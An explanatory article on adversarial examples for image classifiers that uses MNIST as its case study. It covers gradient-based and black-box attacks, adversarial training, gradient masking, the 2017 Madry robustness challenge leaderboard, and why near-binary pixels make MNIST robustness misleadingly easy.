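# MNIST as a misleading testbed for adversarial robustness research

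## What is MNIST, and what does it mean for a classifier to be robust?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and one of the best-known benchmarks in machine learning. From 2013 on, researchers also used it to study adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered in small ways so that a classifier gets them wrong. A defense is a way of building or training the classifier so that such alterations fail, and MNIST became a default test for defenses. Several did very well on it, but much of that success did not carry over to photographs, and part of it depended on the digits' pixels being nearly all black or white. MNIST is therefore a useful case for anyone who tests a safety method on a small problem in the hope that it will work on a large one.

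### The datasets

Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges finished MNIST by the summer of 1994. They took its handwritten digits from larger collections that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released, some written by Census Bureau employees and some by high-school students. According to *The MNIST Database*, they shrank each black-and-white original to fit a 20×20-pixel box and centred it in a 28×28 field. The shrinking left some grey along the edges of the strokes. MNIST has 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. Each image is a list of 784 numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255, so that 0 means background and 1 means full ink.

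Telling the digits apart is easy by modern standards. LeCun and colleagues list test error rates of 12% for a linear classifier, 0.95% for the 1998 neural network LeNet-5, and 0.23%, or 23 images in 10,000, for a 2012 committee of 35 networks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that researchers now widely consider MNIST too easy.

An older worry is that researchers have used the same test set too often. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, checked this by reconstructing 50,000 test digits that had gone missing in the 1990s. A version of LeNet-5 had an error rate of 1.08% on these digits, against 0.82% on the official test set, and the ranking of classifiers stayed broadly the same. So 25 years of reuse had done little damage, and MNIST's problems as a test of robustness have a different source.

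Researchers usually compare MNIST with two datasets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and "natural images" below means photographs of this kind. CIFAR-10, created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most research uses the subset from the annual ImageNet competition, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training photographs.

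### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that would push an image $x$ into a chosen wrong class $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every value in the legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the answer with a general-purpose optimiser. For small networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable but still allowed 51% accuracy, so the direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size.

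A claim that a classifier is "robust" must specify limits on the attacker, since an attacker with no limits could draw a different digit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask every defense to come with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. They argue that without a threat model, either no experiment can refute the defense or any experiment can. For images, the usual threat model allows any change up to a maximum size, written ε. This assumes that no change within that limit alters the image's true class.

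Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a narrow picture of real attackers, but argue that a classifier that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They add that if a defense's robustness claim covers one kind of budget, an adversarial example outside that budget may be worth knowing about but does not break the defense.

### Four ways to measure a change

The size of a change depends on how one measures it. Four measures, or norms, are in common use. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. They can disagree wildly about the same image:

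| Change to an MNIST digit | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235.2 | 784 |
| Every pixel by 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 39.2 | 784 |
| Two pixels from black to white | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

The L2 distance of 8.4 in the top row is the square root of the sum of 784 squared changes of 0.3, which is 0.3 × √784 = 0.3 × 28. An L2 budget of 1.5, a common choice, is far too small to allow that change, but it allows two pixels to flip completely, though not three. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.3 but doesn't allow even one to flip completely. A classifier can therefore be robust to changes limited by one norm and fragile to changes limited by another.

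### Attacks that follow the gradient

Most attacks use the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image records, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

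$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

In this formula, θ is the classifier's weights and $y$ is the correct label. Every pixel value changes by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude method works by starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε$mn$. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the sum shifts by 19.6, although no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A deeper network got 89.4% of the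 altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times on a smaller scale:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes, α is the step size, and Π maps the image to the nearest allowed one. For an L-infinity budget, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Because the attack computes a new gradient at every step, it can follow a curved loss where one large step would overshoot. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point within the budget and took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST.

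PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed change, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but with very similar loss values. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated, higher peaks might exist.

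### Adversarial training

If an attack can produce adversarial examples quickly, a natural defense is to train on them. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network, but their optimiser was too slow to make this practical on a larger scale. Using the faster FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to clean and altered digits during training, and the network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86% to 90%.

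Mądry and colleagues put the idea in a general form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part of the objective is a search for the allowed change δ that increases the classifier's loss the most on a given image. The outer part is a search for weights that keep the average of those worst-case losses low. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights as usual on the altered images. If the inner search were perfect and the final loss close to zero, no allowed attack could succeed on the training data.

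The inner search is never perfect, and a weak one can harm the network. When the budget was large, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to resist only FGSM. They had no robustness to PGD and also did poorly on unaltered images. A strong inner search takes more computation, since 40 steps of PGD require 40 gradient calculations before each weight update.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Security researchers usually assume this much access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights but can often send the model inputs and see its outputs.

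One black-box method works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image that fools one model tends to fool others. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who sends images to the target, collects its labels, trains a substitute model on the labeled images, and runs FGSM on the substitute. With 800 queries and ε = 0.3, 96% of the resulting digits fooled an MNIST classifier on Amazon's servers, and 89% fooled one on Google's.

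Decision-based attacks use only the labels that the target model predicts, and need no substitute model. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as pure noise. It repeatedly takes a small random step sideways and a small step towards the original image, keeping the result only if the model still misclassifies it, until the image looks almost like the original. On an undefended MNIST network, the median change it needed works out to an L2 length of about 1.7, against 1.3 for the best gradient-based attack in the comparison. Its main disadvantage is the number of queries it needs.

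### Gradient masking and BPDA

Such attacks can also be used to check for defenses that only appear to work. A model shows gradient masking when its gradients are useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image gives an attacker no slope to follow, because its output jumps from one label to another. Yet adversarial examples made for a smoother imitation of the classifier will often fool the original.

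Gradient masking can be accidental, and the people who propose a defense may not notice it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list some symptoms. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, although the stronger attacker should never do worse. Random search may also find adversarial examples that PGD missed, or an attack that may change the image by any amount may still fail on some images.

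One common cause is a cleaning step. Suppose a defense passes each image through a function $g$ that rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, and then hands the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has nowhere to go. Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the full defense, rounding included, to see what it predicts. When computing the gradient, the attacker swaps the rounding for a smooth stand-in. Since cleaning is supposed to leave the image more or less as it was, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing at all, which gives

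$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies it to the uncleaned one. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it still leads to adversarial examples. For other non-differentiable layers, the attacker substitutes a different smooth function that resembles the layer. The attacker should use the substitute only to compute the gradient. Attacks that also used it for the prediction worked much less well, or failed outright.

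Adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense, often use BPDA. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and similar techniques to test nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

### Why an attack can only lower the estimate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can try every allowed change to a 784-pixel image, so researchers run an attack on the classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly. An adversarial example proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was too weak. If one attack fools a classifier on 10 images out of 100, and a second fools it on 15, including five that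 the first also found, then together they fool it on 20 and robust accuracy is at most 80%. Further attacks can lower that upper bound but can't raise it.

Published robust accuracies have tended to fall under stronger attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and tested it on more than 50 models from 35 defenses. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy in almost every case, without being tailored to any defense. Only certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's prediction on a given image, can give a lower bound on robust accuracy.

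### Why early work used MNIST, and with what budgets

MNIST was small, familiar and fast to work with, and speed mattered a lot in the early experiments. Szegedy and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for every adversarial example. On MNIST they could do that for whole training sets and several networks, then test each network on the others' adversarial examples. For AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, they reported an average over 64 images. Goodfellow and colleagues also did their main training experiments on MNIST, where they could retrain a network repeatedly with different random seeds and compare its test error with published records. MNIST was still in common use in 2018, when *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, by Schott, Rauber and colleagues, described it as "one of the most common toy datasets in computer vision".

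The budgets differed between datasets from the beginning. The changes that fooled AlexNet averaged about 0.0065 per pixel, roughly a tenth of what the small MNIST networks required. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST and 0.007 in their ImageNet demonstration. They justified the larger value on the grounds that each MNIST pixel means little more than "ink" or "no ink".

The L-infinity budgets that later became usual are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues used both, and *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) mentions 8/255 as a common choice. On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the attacker may change a pixel by 76 levels on MNIST and by 8 on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker could turn any image into a uniform grey square and no classifier could be robust, so the MNIST budget is more than half of what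 would make the task impossible. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained still kept 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST and only 46% on CIFAR-10, although a budget ten times as large should make MNIST the harder test.

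## What did the 2017 MNIST challenge test, and how did the model hold up?

Mądry and colleagues reported 89% accuracy on MNIST under their own attacks. That figure was an upper bound, and other researchers had already broken most earlier defenses, so in June 2017 the group invited outsiders to attack a network of the same kind. The contest ran for almost five years, and the best attack reduced the network's accuracy to 88.00%, so the original estimate was nearly right within the stated threat model.

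### The network and its first results

Mądry and colleagues used a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image to pick up local patterns. It has two layers of these, with 32 and 64 filters, and then a layer of 1,024 ordinary units. After normal training it classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but FGSM with ε = 0.3 cut that to 6.4%. Adversarial training with 40-step PGD at the same budget raised the FGSM figure to 95.6% and cost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10 the group trained a much larger network, using seven PGD steps per batch, and got far worse results:

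| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest PGD attack made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack on MNIST ran 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starting points, and it counted as successful on an image if any of the 20 runs succeeded. With a single start, the model's accuracy was 91.8%.

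Network size mattered a great deal. Mądry and colleagues repeated the MNIST training on a series of networks, starting with one that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and doubling the size each time. Low-capacity networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate classifiers. Larger networks reached a lower loss on adversarial examples. The group hoped that more capacity would also help on CIFAR-10, where they called the robustness "still far from satisfactory". They wrote that their findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach".

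That hope depended partly on their conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. They had trained the network only against PGD, so an open contest could show whether a different attack would find weaknesses that this training had missed.

### How the challenge worked

Mądry and colleagues (2017) published the training code, the architecture and two trained networks, one robust and one ordinary. They kept the weights and random seed of a third network secret. This network was trained the same way as the public robust one but started from different random weights.

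The organisers also published a SHA-256 hash of the file that held the secret weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file that reveals nothing useful about the contents, but practically any change to the file produces a different string. Once the weights were released, anyone could recompute the hash to check that the organisers hadn't swapped the network during the contest.

To enter, a researcher altered all 10,000 MNIST test images and emailed them as a single array with 10,000 rows and 784 columns. Each pixel had to stay within 0.3 of its original value and between 0 and 1. The organisers ran a script that checked these limits and measured the secret network's accuracy on the altered images, where lower accuracy meant a better attack. They then sent back the accuracy and the network's prediction for each image.

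This format left little room for dispute because the altered images were themselves the evidence. Nobody had to trust an entrant's description of the method or reproduce the code. The evaluation also no longer depended on the defenders alone, since anyone who suspected that the defenders' own attacks were too weak could submit a stronger one.

### The black-box phase

While the weights were secret, entrants had to make adversarial examples on their own networks and hope they would transfer. The organisers opened the leaderboard on 28 June with some standard attacks, the best of which lowered the network's accuracy to 96.08%. A week later, Florian Tramèr lowered accuracy to 93.54% by running PGD against three separately trained robust copies of the network.

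The best black-box entry, at 92.76%, came in September from an attack called AdvGAN. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes it in full. AdvGAN trains one neural network, the generator, to produce a small change to a given digit. A second network learns to distinguish altered digits from real ones, and the generator's training rewards changes that fool both that network and the target classifier. Once trained, the generator produces a change for any new digit almost instantly.

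If the target's weights are secret, AdvGAN attacks an imitation of the target and keeps retraining the imitation on its generator's latest images. Against one undefended MNIST network, this retraining raised the success rate from 30.7% to 93.4%. Against the secret challenge network, AdvGAN produced errors on only about 7% of the digits, including those the network misclassified without any attack.

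The organisers had planned to stop after two months but extended the deadline to 15 October because of growing interest. In the conference version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues counted about fifteen submissions. Because there were so few, and black-box attackers had a harder task, the results up to this point were only weak evidence that the network was robust.

### The white-box phase

On 19 October 2017 the organisers released the weights, and on 6 November they opened a second leaderboard for attackers with full access to the network. They accepted entries until 3 May 2022. Mądry and colleagues list these results, among others:

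| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2017 | FGSM | 96.36% |
| 6 November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one start | 92.52% |
| 6 November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| 23 May 2018 | Gradient attack aimed at the best-chosen wrong label | 88.85% |
| 13 August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| 28 February 2019 | Interval attack | 88.42% |
| 28 August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
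| 14 January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| 15 February 2020 | PGD with output-diversified starts | 88.13% |
| 28 October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| 30 August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

Restarting PGD 50 times lowered the network's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. New attacks over the next four years lowered it by another 1.62 points, or 162 digits out of 10,000. The Guided Local Attack still ranked first when the contest closed, and nobody seems to have reported a lower accuracy for these weights since.

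Even some of that last 1.62 points came from extra computation. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) tuned plain PGD and ran it for 1,000 steps from each of 1,800 starting points. This attack reduced the model's accuracy to 88.21%, which would have put plain PGD at the top of the leaderboard at the time. The attack required up to 1.8 million gradient calculations per image, compared with 5,000 for the organisers' 50-restart baseline.

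### How the winning attacks differed from PGD

Restarting PGD helps only if a new starting point leads to a higher local maximum of the loss. Three of the leaderboard attacks were designed to choose better directions or starting points, and a fourth used no gradients.

**Interval attacks.** An ordinary gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single point. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a slope that accounts for a small region around the current image. The method calculates, layer by layer, two parallel linear functions between which the network's output is guaranteed to lie for every image in the region. For example, if the input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, the bounds might be $2x$ and $2x+3$. Their shared slope, 2, is the "interval gradient".

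The attack follows this slope for a number of steps, then runs PGD from the point it reaches. The slope may point the wrong way if the region is large, because the bounds become too loose, and it is little more informative than the ordinary gradient if the region is tiny. At each step, the attack therefore enlarges the region only until the bounds no longer rule out a misclassification or the region reaches a fixed maximum size.

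Wang and colleagues used the interval attack to challenge the conjecture about PGD. They took two digits on which PGD failed and the interval attack succeeded, and ran both attacks from 100,000 random starting points. PGD never found an adversarial example, while the interval attack found more than 50,000. PGD's final loss values were tightly bunched, as Mądry and colleagues had also seen, so the bunching did not show that PGD had come close to the worst case.

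Those two digits were hand-picked, however. On 1,024 random test digits, the interval attack succeeded against the challenge network 11.6% of the time and PGD 7.2%, but this PGD ran for only 40 steps. The organisers' PGD attack with 50 restarts had already caused errors on 10.4% of the full test set, so the interval attack's advantage over a strong PGD attack was closer to one percentage point. The gap was much wider on a network without convolutional layers that Wang and colleagues had adversarially trained. Given equal time, the interval attack succeeded on 56.2% of digits there and PGD on 39.2%. PGD gave a good estimate of the challenge network's robustness, but it could be badly wrong about another adversarially trained network.

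**MultiTargeted.** Suppose $z_i$ is the score that the network gives to class $i$, and $y$ is the correct class. A common loss for PGD is the margin

$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$$

which becomes positive when some wrong class overtakes the right one. At each step PGD pushes up whichever wrong class is currently ahead, even if that class can never win within the budget. MultiTargeted makes a separate run for each wrong class $t$, using the simpler loss $z_t - z_y$.

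Gowal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that has three classes and a single input number. Moving the input to the left raises one wrong class's score above the correct class's, while moving it to the right raises the other wrong class's score, but not enough to change the prediction. PGD from a random start moves right and fails half the time, so two starts succeed with probability 75%. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed. They proved that this guarantee holds for any number of classes if the network behaves linearly over the whole set of allowed changes.

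The robust CIFAR-10 network comes close to that condition. With equal computation, MultiTargeted reduced its accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD. On MNIST, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network does not behave linearly around the test digits, so the number of restarts mattered more than the choice of loss. Their leaderboard entry, which combined the two losses, reduced accuracy to 88.36%.

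**Output-diversified starts.** Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, noticed that random starting points with very different pixels often receive almost the same scores from the network, so many restarts are nearly repeats. Their method draws a random list $w$ of ten numbers between −1 and 1, one for each class. It then takes two steps that increase the weighted sum of the scores $f(x)$:

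$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} f(x_k)\big)\Big)$$

η is the step size, and Π is the same as in PGD. Ordinary PGD then starts from the resulting image, and every restart uses a new $w$. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the scores of different starting points rose from 0.38 to 6.41.

With 20 restarts and equal computation, the better starting points lowered accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10, but only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues still needed 1,000 restarts of 1,000 steps each to reach 88.13% on MNIST. They suspected that the method helps more with highly nonlinear networks, and that the small MNIST network had too few nonlinear layers to benefit much. That explanation fits poorly with the finding that the MNIST network is less linear around its test images than the CIFAR-10 network is around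 its own.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used no gradients. The attack first adds vertical stripes to the digit, each one pixel wide and either ε brighter or ε darker than the original. It then picks a random square of pixels, shifts all of them to the top or the bottom of their allowed range, and queries the network for its scores. If the change brings a wrong class closer to outscoring the correct one, the attack keeps it. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another square. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Fifty runs of up to 20,000 queries each reduced the challenge network's accuracy to 88.25%.

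### Was the network hiding its weaknesses?

The Square Attack result is the best evidence that gradient masking did not inflate the network's score. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so if masking had inflated the score, the attack should have found many adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Instead, it did slightly worse than the best gradient-based attack of the time. This evidence applies only to the L-infinity norm. When Andriushchenko and colleagues measured changes in the L2 norm, they found that gradient masking did mislead PGD.

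Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, also attacked the released network without using its gradients and reduced its accuracy to 91.47%. Square Attack later got it much lower, but it could use up to a million queries per image, while the earlier attack was allowed only 5,000.

There are also signs that few digits were left for other attacks to fool. When Gowal and colleagues counted a digit as fooled if any of their three attacks succeeded on it, accuracy fell to 88.18%, but that was only three more digits than their best single attack had fooled. All three attacks were closely related to PGD, so they might have missed the same weaknesses. However, Square Attack, which works quite differently, came within a tenth of a percentage point of the same accuracy.

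The conjecture about PGD was wrong for some individual digits, where an interval attack succeeded easily and PGD failed 100,000 times. It was still a good forecast of the challenge network's overall accuracy. The 88.00% is still an upper bound, but researchers spent years trying to lower it with methods that had little in common, and the last few entries each fooled the network on only a handful more digits.

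### The CIFAR-10 challenge

In July 2017, Mądry's group started a second contest with the same format on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. According to Mądry and colleagues (2017), no outside entry made the black-box leaderboard. The organisers' own transfer attack, which ran PGD on the public robust network, reduced accuracy to 63.39% and was still in first place when they released the weights on 10 December.

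White-box attackers did somewhat better. A 20-step PGD attack left accuracy at 47.04%, and in August 2018 the Distributionally Adversarial Attack lowered it to 44.71%. This attack, which Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) introduced in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, alters a whole set of images together, so that the change to each image depends on the others. Gowal and colleagues then combined PGD with MultiTargeted and reached 44.03%, using 180,000 gradient steps per image. Output-diversified starts reached 44.00% with 3,000 steps per image.

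Later attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by about three percentage points and the MNIST network's by less than two. The first serious PGD evaluation had been nearly accurate in both cases, which was unusual for a defense of that period. Adversarial training did make both networks more robust within their perturbation budgets.

The best attack reduced accuracy far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The released MNIST network classified 98.4% of clean digits correctly and 88.0% under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from about 87% to 44%, even though the attack had a much smaller budget. Later defenses have narrowed this gap but not closed it. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, the CIFAR-10 models in eleventh to fourteenth place have robust accuracies of about 66% to 67%. These models date from 2020 onwards, and some had far more training data,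 but they are still more than 20 points below the small MNIST network of 2017. Weak attacks can't explain a gap that large, so it must come from the datasets and the budgets.

### Just outside the budget

The contest tested only changes within a fixed L-infinity limit. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, objected that this rule discouraged attacks designed for other norms. The attack in *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018), which did not limit the size of the change, reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 9.79%. Neither result breaks the defense, because the threat model never covered such changes.

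The network was also fragile to slightly larger changes of the kind it had trained on. Mądry and colleagues noticed that its accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) measured the drop on a pretrained MNIST network from the same group. Its accuracy under PGD was 93.71% at ε = 0.3 and 0.02% at ε = 0.4. A digit with changes of 0.4 looks much like one with changes of 0.3 to a human reader, but the larger changes let the attacker push pixels past the fixed cut-offs that the network's first layer had learned to apply.

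## Why is robustness to small per-pixel changes easy on MNIST?

Nearly every pixel in an MNIST digit is close to either 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 makes such a pixel greyer but leaves it closer to its original value than to the other, so a classifier can undo most of an attack by rounding. The adversarially trained networks of the 2017 challenge learned a version of this rounding without being designed to. Rounding the inputs also makes an ordinary network much more robust, although researchers have reported very different gains.

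### How many pixels are grey?

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6%, or about 47 of 784, lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that the median digit also has 47 pixels close enough to the middle of the range for an attacker to push them across it.

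*Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports a third count, with about 82% of pixels near 0, 8% near 1, and the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. That would leave about 7.5% of pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, so the three counts roughly agree. The grey pixels are mostly along the edges of the pen strokes.

### What a cut-off does to an attack

Thresholding at 0.5 replaces a pixel value $x$ by $T(x)$, which is 1 if $x$ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of at most ε to the pixel. The output can differ only if the change carries the pixel across 0.5, so

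$$T(x+\delta)=T(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad |\delta|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ |x-0.5|>\varepsilon$$

When pixels are thresholded at 0.5, an attacker with ε = 0.3 can flip only those with values between 0.2 and 0.8. Thresholding removes any changes to the other 94% before the image reaches the classifier.

Here is an invented row of ten pixels that crosses one pen stroke. The attacker changes every pixel by the full 0.3:

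| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| After the attack | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Original, thresholded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked, thresholded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Thresholding cancels the attack on eight of the ten pixels. Pixels 4 and 8 flip, which moves the stroke one pixel to the right. Two flips is about normal for a row, since 47 grey pixels over 28 rows average 1.7 per row.

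Thresholding makes some changes larger. Each of the two flipped pixels now differs from the original by a full 1, which is more than the attacker could achieve without the defense. But so few pixels flip that the attacker still loses overall. In the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attack's effect depends on the sum of the pixel changes. Without thresholding, that sum can reach 784 × 0.3, or about 235. With thresholding, it is about 47, and all of it falls on the edges of strokes. The attacker can make a stroke slightly thicker, thinner or more ragged, but can no longer add faint patterns to the background. Such patterns strongly affect an ordinary network. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* reports that attacks often altered background pixels, and that the classifier got the digit right once those alterations were removed.

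If an image had no grey pixels, thresholding would undo every L-infinity attack with a budget below 0.5. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an idealised dataset of two-valued images in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). They conjectured that thresholding explains many of the successful defenses on MNIST.

At ε = 0.5 thresholding can't help, because the attacker can change every pixel to 0.5 and turn any digit into the same grey square. The classifier can give that square only one label, so it is wrong about every attacked image of the other nine digits, and its robust accuracy is roughly 10% at best. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The 70% figure came from testing only with FGSM, whose single large step moves pixels past grey.

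### The filters that adversarial training produced

The challenge networks were small enough for Mądry and colleagues to look at most of their weights. They compared the public and secret robust networks with an ordinarily trained one. In the robust networks, only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters did anything, and each of those had a single non-zero weight, so its output at each position depended on just one pixel instead of a small patch:

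$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

Here α is the weight, β is a constant, and ReLU is a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.3. A background pixel gives an output of 0, and it still gives 0 after the attacker raises it to 0.3. For any positive α, the output is zero for pixel values up to β/α, so an attacker with budget ε cannot change the output for a pixel that starts below β/α − ε. If β/α is at least ε, this protects the whole black background, which makes up most of the image.

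A filter of this kind does nothing for the ink, however. If the attacker lowers a pixel from 1 to 0.7, the output falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A later layer can repair this by subtracting one filter from another with a higher cut-off:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.7)$$

This difference is 0 for pixel values up to 0.3, rises gradually between 0.3 and 0.7, and is 0.4 from there upwards. Under attack, it stays at 0 for a black pixel and 0.4 for a white one, so the pair of filters acts like a soft threshold. Mądry and colleagues described the first layer's output as three copies of the image, thresholded at different values. They did not work out how the second layer combines the copies, and reported only that its weights were fairly sparse and covered a wider range than in the ordinary network.

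The robust networks also differed in their last layer, which adds a constant to each digit's score. These constants were far from equal and followed a similar pattern in both networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest this may be because some digits are especially easy to attack, and training makes the network less likely to predict them.

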